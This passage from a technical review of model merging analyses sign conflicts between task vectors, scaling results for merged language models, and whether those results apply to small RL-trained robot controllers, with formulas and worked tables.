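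With more task vectors, some disagreement becomes almost certain. N unrelated vectors all agree on a weight's sign with probability 2^(1−N), which is 50% for two and 0.8% for eight. Trimming lowers the conflict rate. If each vector keeps a random share q of its entries, it raises a given weight with probability q/2 and lowers it with probability q/2. A weight has no conflict if no vector raises it or no vector lowers it, so

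P(conflict) = 1 − 2(1 − q/2)^N + (1 − q)^N

The last term corrects for weights that no vector changes, which the middle term counts twice. These are the conflict rates for unrelated vectors:

| Task vectors | All entries kept | 20% of entries kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2% |
| 4 | 87.5% | 10% |
| 8 | 99.2% | 31% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 41% |

This formula does not depend on the number of weights, so unrelated task vectors have as many conflicts per weight in a large model as in a small one.

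### When a sign conflict does harm

Yadav and colleagues, who designed TIES, measured sign conflicts among ten public fine-tunes of BERT on three language tasks. The conflict rate rose to almost 80% as they trimmed less, but ten unrelated vectors would reach 79% with 40% of their entries kept. The rates were also similar among fine-tunes for a single task. Averaging models trained on the same task often improves them, so a high conflict rate can't be enough to ruin a merge.

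Whether a sign conflict matters depends on the merging rule and on the curvature of the loss, which neither the cosine nor a count of sign conflicts includes. Suppose training has brought specialist A to the lowest point of its loss, and moving one weight by δ from there raises the loss by ½hδ², where h is the curvature. If A's training changed the weight by a and B's changed it by b, adding B's full change to A raises A's loss by ½hb². The sign of a makes no difference, because overshooting A's value raises the loss as much as undershooting it by the same amount. Averaging the two changes instead leaves the weight ½(b − a) away from A's value, which raises A's loss by ⅛h(b − a)². For changes of size 1, that increase is ½h if the signs conflict and zero if they agree.

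*Decouple before Integration* (2026) compared a supervised task vector with one from RL and found opposite signs at 44.91% of the weights, which it treats as severe interference. Two unrelated vectors would conflict at 50% of the weights if both changed every weight, and at 45% if 10% of the weights were unchanged in at least one vector. The conflict rate fell steadily as the paper made the supervised vector sparser and compared it with the largest 10% of the RL vector's entries. Trimming would also reduce conflict between unrelated vectors. If each kept a random 10% of its entries, they would overlap at only 1% of the weights and conflict at 0.5%.

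A sign-conflict rate also counts every weight equally. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) examined 13 task vectors for an encoder that makes each decision in a single pass. The parts of the network that produce its outputs hold 6.3% of the parameters but about half of the squared weight change, so a conflict rate for the whole network would mostly describe the other 94%. The length of a task vector alone can't separate a learned skill from training noise. The specialists differed from the general model by 0.46 to 0.52% of the length of its weight vector, while two general models trained with different random seeds differed by 0.47%.

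In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) attribute collapse, a severe loss of performance after merging, to tasks that need incompatible internal representations rather than to conflicts between individual weights. They detect this incompatibility from the distance between hidden states.

### Overlap in wider networks

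None of these papers tracks sign conflicts across several sizes of the same model. *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (2026) comes closest, but it measured overlap. It trained networks of different widths for a prediction task and a planning task, marked the half of the weights that changed most for each task, and counted the weights marked for both.

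About 41 to 42% of all weights carried both marks at widths from 32 to 128, compared with 33 to 34% at widths of 256 and 512. Two random halves would share 25% of the weights, and two identical halves would share 50%. The wider networks' overlap was therefore roughly halfway between the narrow networks' overlap and the chance level, but the tasks still competed for many of the same weights. The paper concludes that extra capacity doesn't resolve the conflict in this range. It counts a weight as a conflict even when both tasks push it in the same direction, so the result doesn't measure sign conflicts.

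### Merging from 1 to 64 billion weights

In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) measured performance directly. They used PaLM-2, a Google language model, at 1, 8, 24 and 64 billion weights. Each size had two base models, one only pretrained and one also trained on written instructions (instruction tuning). They fine-tuned eight specialists from each base model by supervised learning, for tasks such as summarising and answering questions.

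They merged two, four, six or eight specialists with four rules and repeated every setting with three random choices of tasks, for 384 merges in total. The table shows how much of the specialists' scores the merges of all eight retained, with 1 meaning no loss:

| | 1B | 8B | 24B | 64B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained base, plain averaging | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Pretrained base, task arithmetic | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
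| Pretrained base, TIES | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Pretrained base, joint training | 0.87 | 1.06 | 1.20 | 0.96 |
| Instruction-tuned base, plain averaging | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Instruction-tuned base, task arithmetic | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Instruction-tuned base, TIES | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Instruction-tuned base, joint training | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Larger models generally retained more, but whether the base model was instruction-tuned mattered more than its size. Merges of instruction-tuned models with 1 billion weights retained more than merges of pretrained models with 64 billion. Part of this advantage may come from skill the instruction-tuned models had before specialist training. Plain averaging keeps only an eighth of each specialist's change, yet it retained 0.83 even at the smallest size. The results tables omit the base models' own scores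 on these tasks, so one can't tell how much the merges added.

The trend has exceptions. Averaging eight instruction-tuned specialists worked worse at 24 billion weights than at 1 billion, and so did TIES with the pretrained base. With the pretrained base, most of the benefit of size appeared only between 24 and 64 billion weights.

Yadav, Vu and colleagues also conclude that more specialists can be merged when the models are larger. This holds for the pretrained base, where going from two specialists to eight lowered the task-arithmetic score from 0.66 to 0.39 at the smallest size and from 0.80 to 0.67 at the largest. With the instruction-tuned base, the larger model scored higher throughout, but its score fell by no less than the smaller model's, from 1.00 to 0.93 at 64 billion weights compared with 0.91 to 0.86 at 1 billion.

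Merging more specialists often helped on tasks that none of them had trained on. With eight instruction-tuned specialists, task arithmetic beat the base model by 5% at 1 billion weights, 18% at 24 billion and 9% at 64 billion. Joint training gained 11%, 18% and 5% at the same sizes, so merging had the advantage only at the largest. With the pretrained base, joint training beat merging at every size, and by a wide margin from 8 billion weights up.

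At 64 billion weights, all four merging rules gave nearly the same results with the instruction-tuned base. Yadav, Vu and colleagues suspect that large models have so many spare weights that resolving conflicts no longer matters much. They did not measure the task vectors' cosines, sign conflicts or lengths, so there could be other explanations. For example, training might have changed the larger models' weights less, relative to the weights' magnitude, since by default specialists of every size trained for 2,000 steps at the same learning rate.

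### A scaling law for merging

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to 10,506 merges of Qwen2.5 language models. The specialists covered nine subjects: five branches of mathematics, three sciences and programming. All of them learned by supervised training on solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. The formula is

E[L] = L* + B·N^(−β) + A₀·N^(−γ)/(k + b)

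- L is the cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens of held-out text, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. E[L] is its average over the possible choices of specialists.
- N is the size of the base model in billions of weights, and k is the number of specialists merged.
- L* is the loss that would remain in an infinitely large model.
- B sets how much further loss depends on size, and β how fast that part falls as the model grows.
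- A₀ sets the extra loss from merging only a few specialists, and γ how fast this extra loss shrinks with size.
- b is a small correction that matters mostly when k is small.

The first two terms form a floor that the loss approaches as k grows. For biology with plain averaging, the fitted values are L* = 0.639, B = 0.620, β = 0.372, A₀ = 0.159 and b = 0.023, while γ is practically zero. At 32 billion weights, the floor is 0.639 + 0.620 × 32^(−0.372) = 0.809. Merging five specialists adds 0.159/5.023 = 0.032, so the predicted loss is 0.841. The same calculation gives:

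| Specialists merged | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 1.597 | 1.520 | 1.473 | 1.459 | 1.442 |
| 32 billion weights | 0.965 | 0.888 | 0.841 | 0.827 | 0.809 |

Merging nine specialists instead of one lowers the loss by 0.138 at both sizes, and merging five achieves 90% of that reduction. This is typical of the fits, where the median curve reached 85% of its total improvement at five specialists and 90% at six. Fitting the formula to merges of one, two and four specialists was enough to predict the rest of a curve.

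Wang, Gu and colleagues call larger models easier to merge because their loss is lower for any given k and because they need fewer specialists to get close to the floor. But larger language models have lower loss even without merging, and they need about as many specialists as smaller ones. In the biology example, getting within 0.02 of the floor takes eight specialists at either size. With plain averaging, the extra loss shrinks little with model size in eight of the nine subjects, where γ is below 0.03. The exception is programming, where γ is 0.137 and the extra loss shrinks by 43% between 0.5 and 32 billion weights. Averaged over all subjects, going from one specialist to nine lowered the measured loss by 0.077 at 0.5 billion weights and by 0.063 at 32 billion, a modest difference.

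The 1/k shape follows from averaging. Consider a single weight with loss ½h(w − w*)², where w* is the best value, and suppose the specialists' changes to it have mean μ and variance s². Averaging k randomly chosen specialists leaves the expected change at μ but reduces its variance to s²/k, so

E[L] = ½h(θ_base + μ − w*)² + ½hs²/k

The last term reflects how much the random choice of specialists matters, not interference in the sense of skill lost by a specialist. At k = 1, the biology loss is an average over all nine specialists, eight of which trained on other subjects. Suppose the biology specialist had a loss of 0.70 and the others averaged 1.00. The average over all nine would be 0.967, close to the table's value at 32 billion weights. A merge of all nine with a loss of 0.827 would improve on this average but still be worse at biology than the biology specialist.

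Different merging rules also gave similar results, which differed by at most 2% for eight specialists at 32 billion weights. The settings made this likely, because task arithmetic used λ = 0.8/k for k specialists, which gives 80% of the change that plain averaging makes, and TIES ran without trimming. The comparison did not test the larger values of λ that usually distinguish task arithmetic from averaging.

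Cross-entropy is a limited measure because it averages over tokens. Suppose one merge lowers the log-probability of each of 100 tokens by 0.01, and another lowers it by 1 for only the token that decides the answer. Both raise the average loss by 0.01, but the first hardly changes the answers, while the second cuts the deciding token's probability by 63%. The test also feeds the model recorded text, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes, as an agent or a robot must. Wang, Gu and colleagues leave other measures, including robustness and safety, to later work.

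The formula also held for two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion weights. The paper lists Qwen sizes up to 72 billion, but its appendix describes the values at 72 billion as forecasts, so the fitted values are more reliable up to 32 billion.

### How many specialists one network can hold

Adding specialists can cause interference even if their task vectors are all orthogonal. If n such vectors each have length 1 and task arithmetic scales them by λ, the merged model contains each specialist's own change with length λ, plus changes from the others with a combined length of λ√(n − 1). The unwanted part is as long as the specialist's own part when n is 2, and 2.6 times as long when n is 8. Neither λ nor the size of the network affects this ratio. The unwanted change might still do less harm in a larger network if more of it falls in directions that don't affect the task.

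Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, argue that the number of useful specialists has an upper limit. They model each specialist's LoRA weights as Gaussian with variance σ² and correlation ρ between specialists. An equal average of n specialists then has variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The variance falls towards σ²ρ as specialists are added, but each one reduces it by less than the one before. If the average reduction per added specialist must be at least Δ, the number of specialists, n, can't exceed σ²(1 − ρ)/Δ. Requiring the last specialist alone to reduce the variance by at least Δ is stricter, because its reduction is σ²(1 − ρ)/(n(n − 1)). A limit of 30 specialists under the average requirement becomes 6 under this one.

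A smaller variance doesn't necessarily mean better performance. The average of eight uncorrelated vectors is only 35% as long as each of them, which may reduce noise but also dilutes eight different skills. The result also covers only averages, whereas task arithmetic with a fixed λ produces a longer vector as n grows.

In their experiments, Wang, Xu and colleagues merged up to ten supervised LoRA specialists with GENOME and Model Swarms, two methods that search for good combinations. Averaging their scores over six language benchmarks gives:

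| Specialists merged | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GENOME | 40.6 | 42.7 | 42.8 | 42.5 | 42.4 |
| Model Swarms | 40.3 | 42.8 | 42.5 | 42.3 | 42.6 |

Most of the gain came from the third and fourth specialists. Beyond four, the averages varied by about half a point, while repeated runs on a single benchmark typically varied by 0.2 to 1.5 points. Performance therefore levelled off but did not fail, contrary to what the paper's title suggests.

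Another of their experiments varied both model size and the number of models merged. They merged specialists for physics, chemistry and biology, then added finance and medicine, and scored both merges on the three sciences. On a title-writing test, adding the two specialists lowered the average score by 0.8 points for Gemma 2 2B and raised it by 0.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. This fits the idea that larger models can hold more specialists, but the differences are small and the two models come from different families.

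Hitit and colleagues found a different pattern when they merged public fine-tunes. They drew 15 random subsets for each merge size from two to ten models. For all four base models, task arithmetic kept improving on average as they added models, up to all twelve. But these scores measure general ability, and as with PaLM-2's unfamiliar tasks, adding specialists can raise them even while each specialist's own skill declines.

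Their results for Model Stock, a rule that uses the angle θ between task vectors, show what low cosines do to such a rule. Model Stock moves from the base model towards the plain average by a fraction

t = n cos θ / (1 + (n − 1) cos θ)

With twelve models and a cosine of 0.05, t is 0.39, so each specialist contributes about 3% of its change. At a cosine of 0.01, each contributes less than 1%. Hitit and colleagues found that the merged model's weights and scores both stayed very close to the base model's. A rule that treats disagreement as noise will discard most of what unrelated specialists learned.

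### How long the specialists trained

Training a specialist for longer can improve its own performance but make merged models worse. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) compared supervised specialists trained for 256 and 2,048 steps. In vision, longer training raised the specialists' average accuracy from 88.4 to 90.0%, but it lowered the accuracy of merged models by about 3% with task arithmetic, TIES and DARE, and by only about 1% with methods based on singular values. In language, it raised the specialists' average accuracy from 78.2 to 81.9%, but lowered the accuracy of merged models by at least 2.4% with every merging method.

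The same study repeated the language experiment with T5 models of 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion weights. At all three sizes, the accuracy of task-arithmetic merges rose, peaked at an intermediate number of steps and then fell. Comparing sizes after a fixed number of steps can mislead, because one may be near its peak and another well past it.

*Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026), a workshop paper from Amazon Web Services, tested language models of up to 4 billion weights and found that the best training duration for specialists depends on the merging rule. It measured each specialist's training relative to the checkpoint with the best validation score. DARE followed by TIES was stable across durations and worked slightly better with specialists trained past this point. Greedy Soup, which adds a specialist only if the merge improves on validation data, selected undertrained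 specialists more often in the smaller models but selected more evenly at 4 billion weights.

The paper attributes the difference to how each rule handles noise. Plain averaging passes on every change from an overtrained specialist, while DARE and TIES remove some of them. A developer who keeps several checkpoints of each specialist can try merging earlier ones, which takes far less compute than retraining.

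### RL-trained specialists of different sizes

Ren and colleagues come closest to comparing model sizes for RL. They used TIES to merge pairs of specialists at 3, 8 and 24 billion weights. After merging, the supervised specialists lost between 17.7 and 35.6% of their instruction-following scores, depending on the base model, while the specialists trained with GRPO ranged from a 4.6% loss to a 0.4% gain.

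The experiment can't isolate the effect of size, because the two smaller models are different versions of Llama and the largest is a Mistral model. It also merged only two specialists at a time. When Wu, Yang and colleagues merged five specialists, the merged models lost almost nothing on average at either 4 or 8 billion weights, but the smaller base model was much stronger than the larger one before RL. Zhang, Fu and colleagues merged 18 kitchen specialists, but tested only one size of robot policy.

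## Whether scaling results for large pretrained models apply to small controllers

Merging has mostly worked better in larger language models, but merging controllers may not get easier as controllers grow. Most controllers in merging experiments have fewer than a million weights, about a thousandth as many as the smallest language models in the scaling studies, and they differ from those models in much more than size.

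Some of the evidence that larger language models merge better is also weaker than it looks. When Wang, Gu and colleagues merged nine specialists, the merged model's average loss fell by 41.9% as model size grew from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, but the average loss of a single specialist fell by about 40% too. The PaLM-2 experiments are stronger evidence because they compared each merged model with its own specialists.

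### The one comparison of controller sizes

Only Lawson and Qureshi seem to have compared merged controllers of very different sizes. Merging lowered their Decision Transformers' scores by 32 points when the models were initialized from ChibiT and by 9 points when they were initialized from GPT-2. GPT-2's transformer is about 140 times larger, but it was also pretrained on much more text, about 40 gigabytes from the web compared with about 100 million words of Wikipedia for ChibiT.

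Pretraining can matter even when size is fixed, since starting from ChibiT was enough to raise the small network's merged score. To separate the effects of size and pretraining, one could train a network of GPT-2's size on ChibiT's text alone, or start all the specialists of that size from the same random weights.

Lawson and Qureshi's jointly trained base model was intermediate in size, with about 9 million weights, and had no language pretraining. But they didn't fine-tune the models merged from it, so those results shouldn't be treated as an intermediate case between the other two.

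### What differs besides size

| | Language models in scaling studies | Small controllers | Likely effect on merging controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Broad, and shared by all specialists | Often none, or one related task | Harder |
| Spare capacity | Probably large | Depends on width and number of tasks | Harder if little is spare |
| Distance from the start | Usually short | Long if training starts from random weights | Harder |
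| Training | Supervised | Often online RL | Unclear |
| Scoring | Recorded text or separate questions | Total reward while acting | Harder |
| Task label | In the prompt | Only if a developer adds one | Harder without a label |

Of the factors that might affect merging, pretraining has the best evidence. When Yadav, Vu and colleagues merged PaLM-2 models, the quality of the base model mattered more than a 64-fold difference in size. Enlarging a controller that has no pretrained base may therefore do little to improve merging.

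Spare capacity should help merging if training changes different parts of the network for each specialist. But nothing coordinates separate training runs, so they may all change the same neurons and leave the same ones unused.

Whether training moves the weights too far for merging depends on how much change a policy can tolerate. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measured this tolerance on simple control and grid-world tasks by adding random noise to the weights of trained policies, 64 copies at a time, and recording how much noise made half of the copies fail. Policies trained with evolution strategies tolerated 2.2 to 5.7 times as much noise as policies trained with PPO, depending on the definition of failure. This may be because evolution strategies score noisy copies of the policy during training. Small controllers trained with on-policy RL may therefore tolerate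 little change from a merge, although a merge adds another specialist's weight changes rather than random noise.

Online RL could also make merging easier. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) argues that GRPO causes less interference between tasks' gradients than supervised training, because it compares several answers to the same prompt. Suppose the weight change u + a makes one answer more likely, and u − a makes another more likely. Supervised training on the first answer moves the weights along u + a. GRPO rewards the first answer and penalises the second, so u cancels and only a remains. If two tasks have opposing values of u, that component causes conflict between their supervised updates but is absent from their GRPO updates.

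PPO also subtracts a baseline from the reward, so a controller's policy may benefit in the same way. However, Ren and colleagues attribute much of RL's advantage to updates that shrink as a language model masters its task. A controller that starts from random weights is far from mastering its task for much of its training. Many PPO implementations also rescale the advantage estimates in every batch, which works against this shrinking.

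Extra weights don't by themselves solve the problem of closed-loop scoring. For example, consider the two stable linear controllers whose average made the state double at every step. If each weight were replaced with 1,000 weights that read the same input and are each a thousandth as large, both controllers would behave exactly as before, and so would their unstable average. A larger network helps only if training it produces specialists whose behaviour combines better.

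Task labels are common in joint training. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) uses one extra network input per task, set to 1 for the current task and 0 for the others. In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (Nauman, Cygan and colleagues, 2025), the network learns a short list of numbers, called an embedding, for each task. Embeddings worked better than a separate output layer per task at every network size tested. A specialist trained on one task receives only one label, so its training doesn't teach it how its behaviour should depend on the label.

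### How size affects joint training

The closest evidence on size and interference in controllers comes from joint training. McLean and colleagues used SAC, an off-policy online algorithm, to train simulated robot arms on 10 or 50 Meta-World tasks. SAC trains a policy (the actor) together with a critic. Each network had three hidden layers of up to 4,096 neurons each, so the largest had about 34 million weights between its hidden layers.

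These plain networks matched or beat each of the tested architectures designed to reduce interference between tasks when they had as many weights. The best of those architectures, MOORE, succeeded in 83.2% of attempts on the 10 tasks and 72.0% on the 50. Wider plain networks did better still, with diminishing returns.

Most of the benefit of greater width came from the critic. Starting with an actor and a critic of width 1,024, McLean and colleagues could shrink the actor to 400 or even 200 with little loss in performance, but shrinking the critic the same way hurt performance substantially. This limits the result's relevance to merging, because a finished controller needs only its actor.

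They counted dormant neurons, which hardly respond to any input and are a sign that a network is losing its ability to learn, but they didn't measure gradient conflict. With 10 tasks, the share of dormant neurons rose with width, but with 50 tasks even the widest networks had almost none. Spare capacity therefore depends on how much a network has to learn as well as on its size. A large specialist for one task might have plenty, but another specialist's skill wouldn't necessarily fit into it.

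Nauman and colleagues measured gradient conflict in SAC agents for continuous control, varying the critic from about 1 million to 1 billion weights. On nine simulated humanoid tasks, the share of conflicting gradients fell as the critic grew. Performance levelled off at around 64 million weights when the tasks were trained separately, but kept improving beyond 250 million when they were trained jointly. The share of conflicts also fell for agents trained on a single task, so competition between tasks can't be the whole explanation.

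The benefit of size also depended on the network's design. Nauman and colleagues used normalisation, connections that skip layers, and a critic that predicts a distribution of rewards. Their plain networks got worse as they grew, unlike those of McLean and colleagues, who used easier and more similar tasks.

There is less evidence from on-policy RL. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) trained robots jointly with PPO and found that methods for resolving gradient conflicts consistently improved performance. The lowest cosine similarities between tasks were lower in the critic than in the actor. A special architecture beat the plain network by roughly 16% in success rate on 50 Meta-World tasks, but the plain network eventually did better on 10 tasks. This doesn't directly contradict McLean and colleagues, who compared networks with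 the same number of weights.

Kong, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer*, varied the size of the policy itself. They used offline RL on up to 160 simulated control tasks. Their Decision Transformers received a short recorded example of the task in place of a label. Beyond about 20 million weights, enlarging the network brought no meaningful improvement. The table gives average scores for the smallest and largest networks:

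| Tasks | 1.47 million weights | 173 million weights | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82.4 | 88.2 | 5.8 |
| 80 | 65.1 | 75.7 | 10.6 |
| 160 | 61.5 | 71.7 | 10.2 |

When the number of tasks rose from 10 to 160, the small network's performance fell by 21 points and the large one's by 16.5. Making the network 118 times larger thus prevented only about a fifth of the loss. Kong and colleagues got better results by giving small groups of tasks their own weights, much as MergeVLA keeps parts of its specialists separate.

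They also report that gradient conflict grows with the number of tasks, steeply up to 40 tasks and hardly at all after that. They measure conflict by the average cosine between each task's gradient and the sum of all the gradients. For n unrelated gradients of equal length, this cosine is 1/√n, which is 0.32 for 10 tasks, 0.16 for 40 and 0.08 for 160. Unrelated tasks would therefore produce a similar curve even if none of their gradients opposed each other.

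### Conflicting gradients and conflicting task vectors

Joint training and merging involve different kinds of conflict. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) defines two tasks as conflicting in joint training when the cosine between their gradients is negative, so a small gradient step on one task harms the other. Both gradients are computed at the same weights. A task vector instead adds up all the steps a specialist took when trained alone, and the specialists' weights differ after the first step.

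The same conflict can be harmless in joint training and damaging in a merge. Suppose a controller should output 1 for forwards and −1 for backwards, and computes

w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + b

where c_1 is 1 for forwards and 0 for backwards, c_2 is the reverse, and all three weights start at 0. The forward specialist raises w_1 and b equally and stops when both reach ½. The backward specialist lowers w_2 and b to −½. Adding their task vectors cancels b, so the merged controller outputs only ½ and −½.

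Joint training starts with the same conflict over b, and the cosine between the two gradients is −½. But since b stays at 0, neither task is solved when its label weight reaches a magnitude of ½, so training continues until w_1 is 1 and w_2 is −1, which solves both.

In this example, extra weights help a merge only if they respond to one task and not the other. If each task has m label weights and all tasks share s weights like b, the merged controller keeps m/(m + s) of each output. With nine label weights for every shared weight, it keeps 90%. If m and s stay equal as the controller grows, it keeps half at any size.

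Gradients can also conflict when task vectors agree. Suppose a single weight starts at 0 and the best values for two tasks are 1 and 3. Both task vectors are positive, but joint training with squared error settles at 2, where the two gradients are equal and opposite. The same is true wherever joint training on two tasks settles, unless both gradients are zero. A larger network may therefore have fewer gradient conflicts because it can solve both tasks at once, which wouldn't show that separately trained specialists can be added.

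Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, calculated how far merging and joint training drift apart. They compared task arithmetic with scaling factor λ, after each specialist trained for k epochs of full-batch gradient descent at learning rate η, with k epochs of joint training at learning rate λη. The results are identical after one epoch. After that they differ by

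η²C + terms of order η³

where C depends on the curvature of the losses and on how much each task's gradient differs from the joint one. In the example above, with η = 0.1 and λ = 1, w_1 is 0.1 after one step either way. After two steps it is 0.19 with joint training and 0.18 in the merge, a difference of exactly η². For feed-forward classifiers, their upper bound on C grows like k(k − 1)/2, which is 45 for ten epochs and 4,950 for a hundred.

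In their tests on seven image datasets, the gradients from the first five epochs had cosine similarities above 0.8 with the first epoch's gradient. For short fine-tuning runs like these, it is reasonable to treat reducing gradient conflict as a way to reduce interference. This reasoning applies much less well to controllers trained by online RL. They often take many thousands of steps, usually with Adam, which the theorem doesn't cover. Their training data also changes with the policy, so a specialist's later gradients may come from states that a jointly trained policy would never visit.

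Using a smaller λ doesn't make the task vector from a long training run more like a single gradient step. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) separates a task vector into the sum of the gradients at the starting weights and a correction for how earlier steps changed later ones. Halving the learning rate halves the sum but quarters the leading correction. Halving λ halves both, so their ratio stays the same.

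### The case for transfer and the case against

The case for applying the scaling results to small controllers is strongest when the controllers share a broadly pretrained base. The scaling law's 1/k shape doesn't depend on language, because it follows from averaging. Wang, Gu and colleagues derive this shape by assuming a smooth loss and specialists that stay close to the base. Controllers fine-tuned briefly from a common base could meet both conditions, at least while the robot stays stable under the merged controller.

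Nauman and colleagues have shown how to build such a base with online RL. They trained agents on several humanoid tasks and then fine-tuned them on new ones, such as running and jumping hurdles. Larger agents, and agents that had trained on more tasks, did better on the new tasks. In a test with a simulated hand, the agent used 300 steps of experience to choose among the task embeddings it already had. It could then manipulate new objects in over 90% of attempts, with no change to its policy or critic. If a larger base needs smaller changes to learn each new task, the policies fine-tuned from it should also be easier to merge.

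One reason to doubt that the scaling results apply to small controllers is that the derivation gives only the 1/k shape, not how the curvature of the loss and the spread of the task vectors change with network size. Wang, Gu and colleagues estimated the effect of size by fitting curves to language models with at least 0.5 billion weights. Extending their biology curve down to the 596,000 weights of a small Decision Transformer gives a loss of about 10.5 per token, however many specialists are merged. Guessing at random among Qwen's roughly 150,000 tokens would give a loss of 11.9. The formula therefore predicts a nearly useless language model at a size where Decision Transformers control simulated robots well.

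Loss on text also can't be converted into a controller's total reward. A small rise in loss usually makes a language model slightly worse, but a small change in a controller's weights can make it unstable. Pretraining doesn't guarantee a good merge either. VLAs are pretrained, have written task labels and in some cases have billions of weights, yet several simple merges of them scored zero. Giving the specialists a shared action interface helped GR00T far more than any known effect of size.

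The scaling results could plausibly apply to large controllers fine-tuned from the same broadly trained policy, but they give little reason to expect the same of small controllers trained from scratch. One could test this by jointly training base policies of several widths on the same tasks, fine-tuning specialists from each base with the same RL algorithm, and merging those specialists without further training. The test should vary the width of the actor, because the actor is the network a merged controller keeps, and should score the merged controllers on complete runs.
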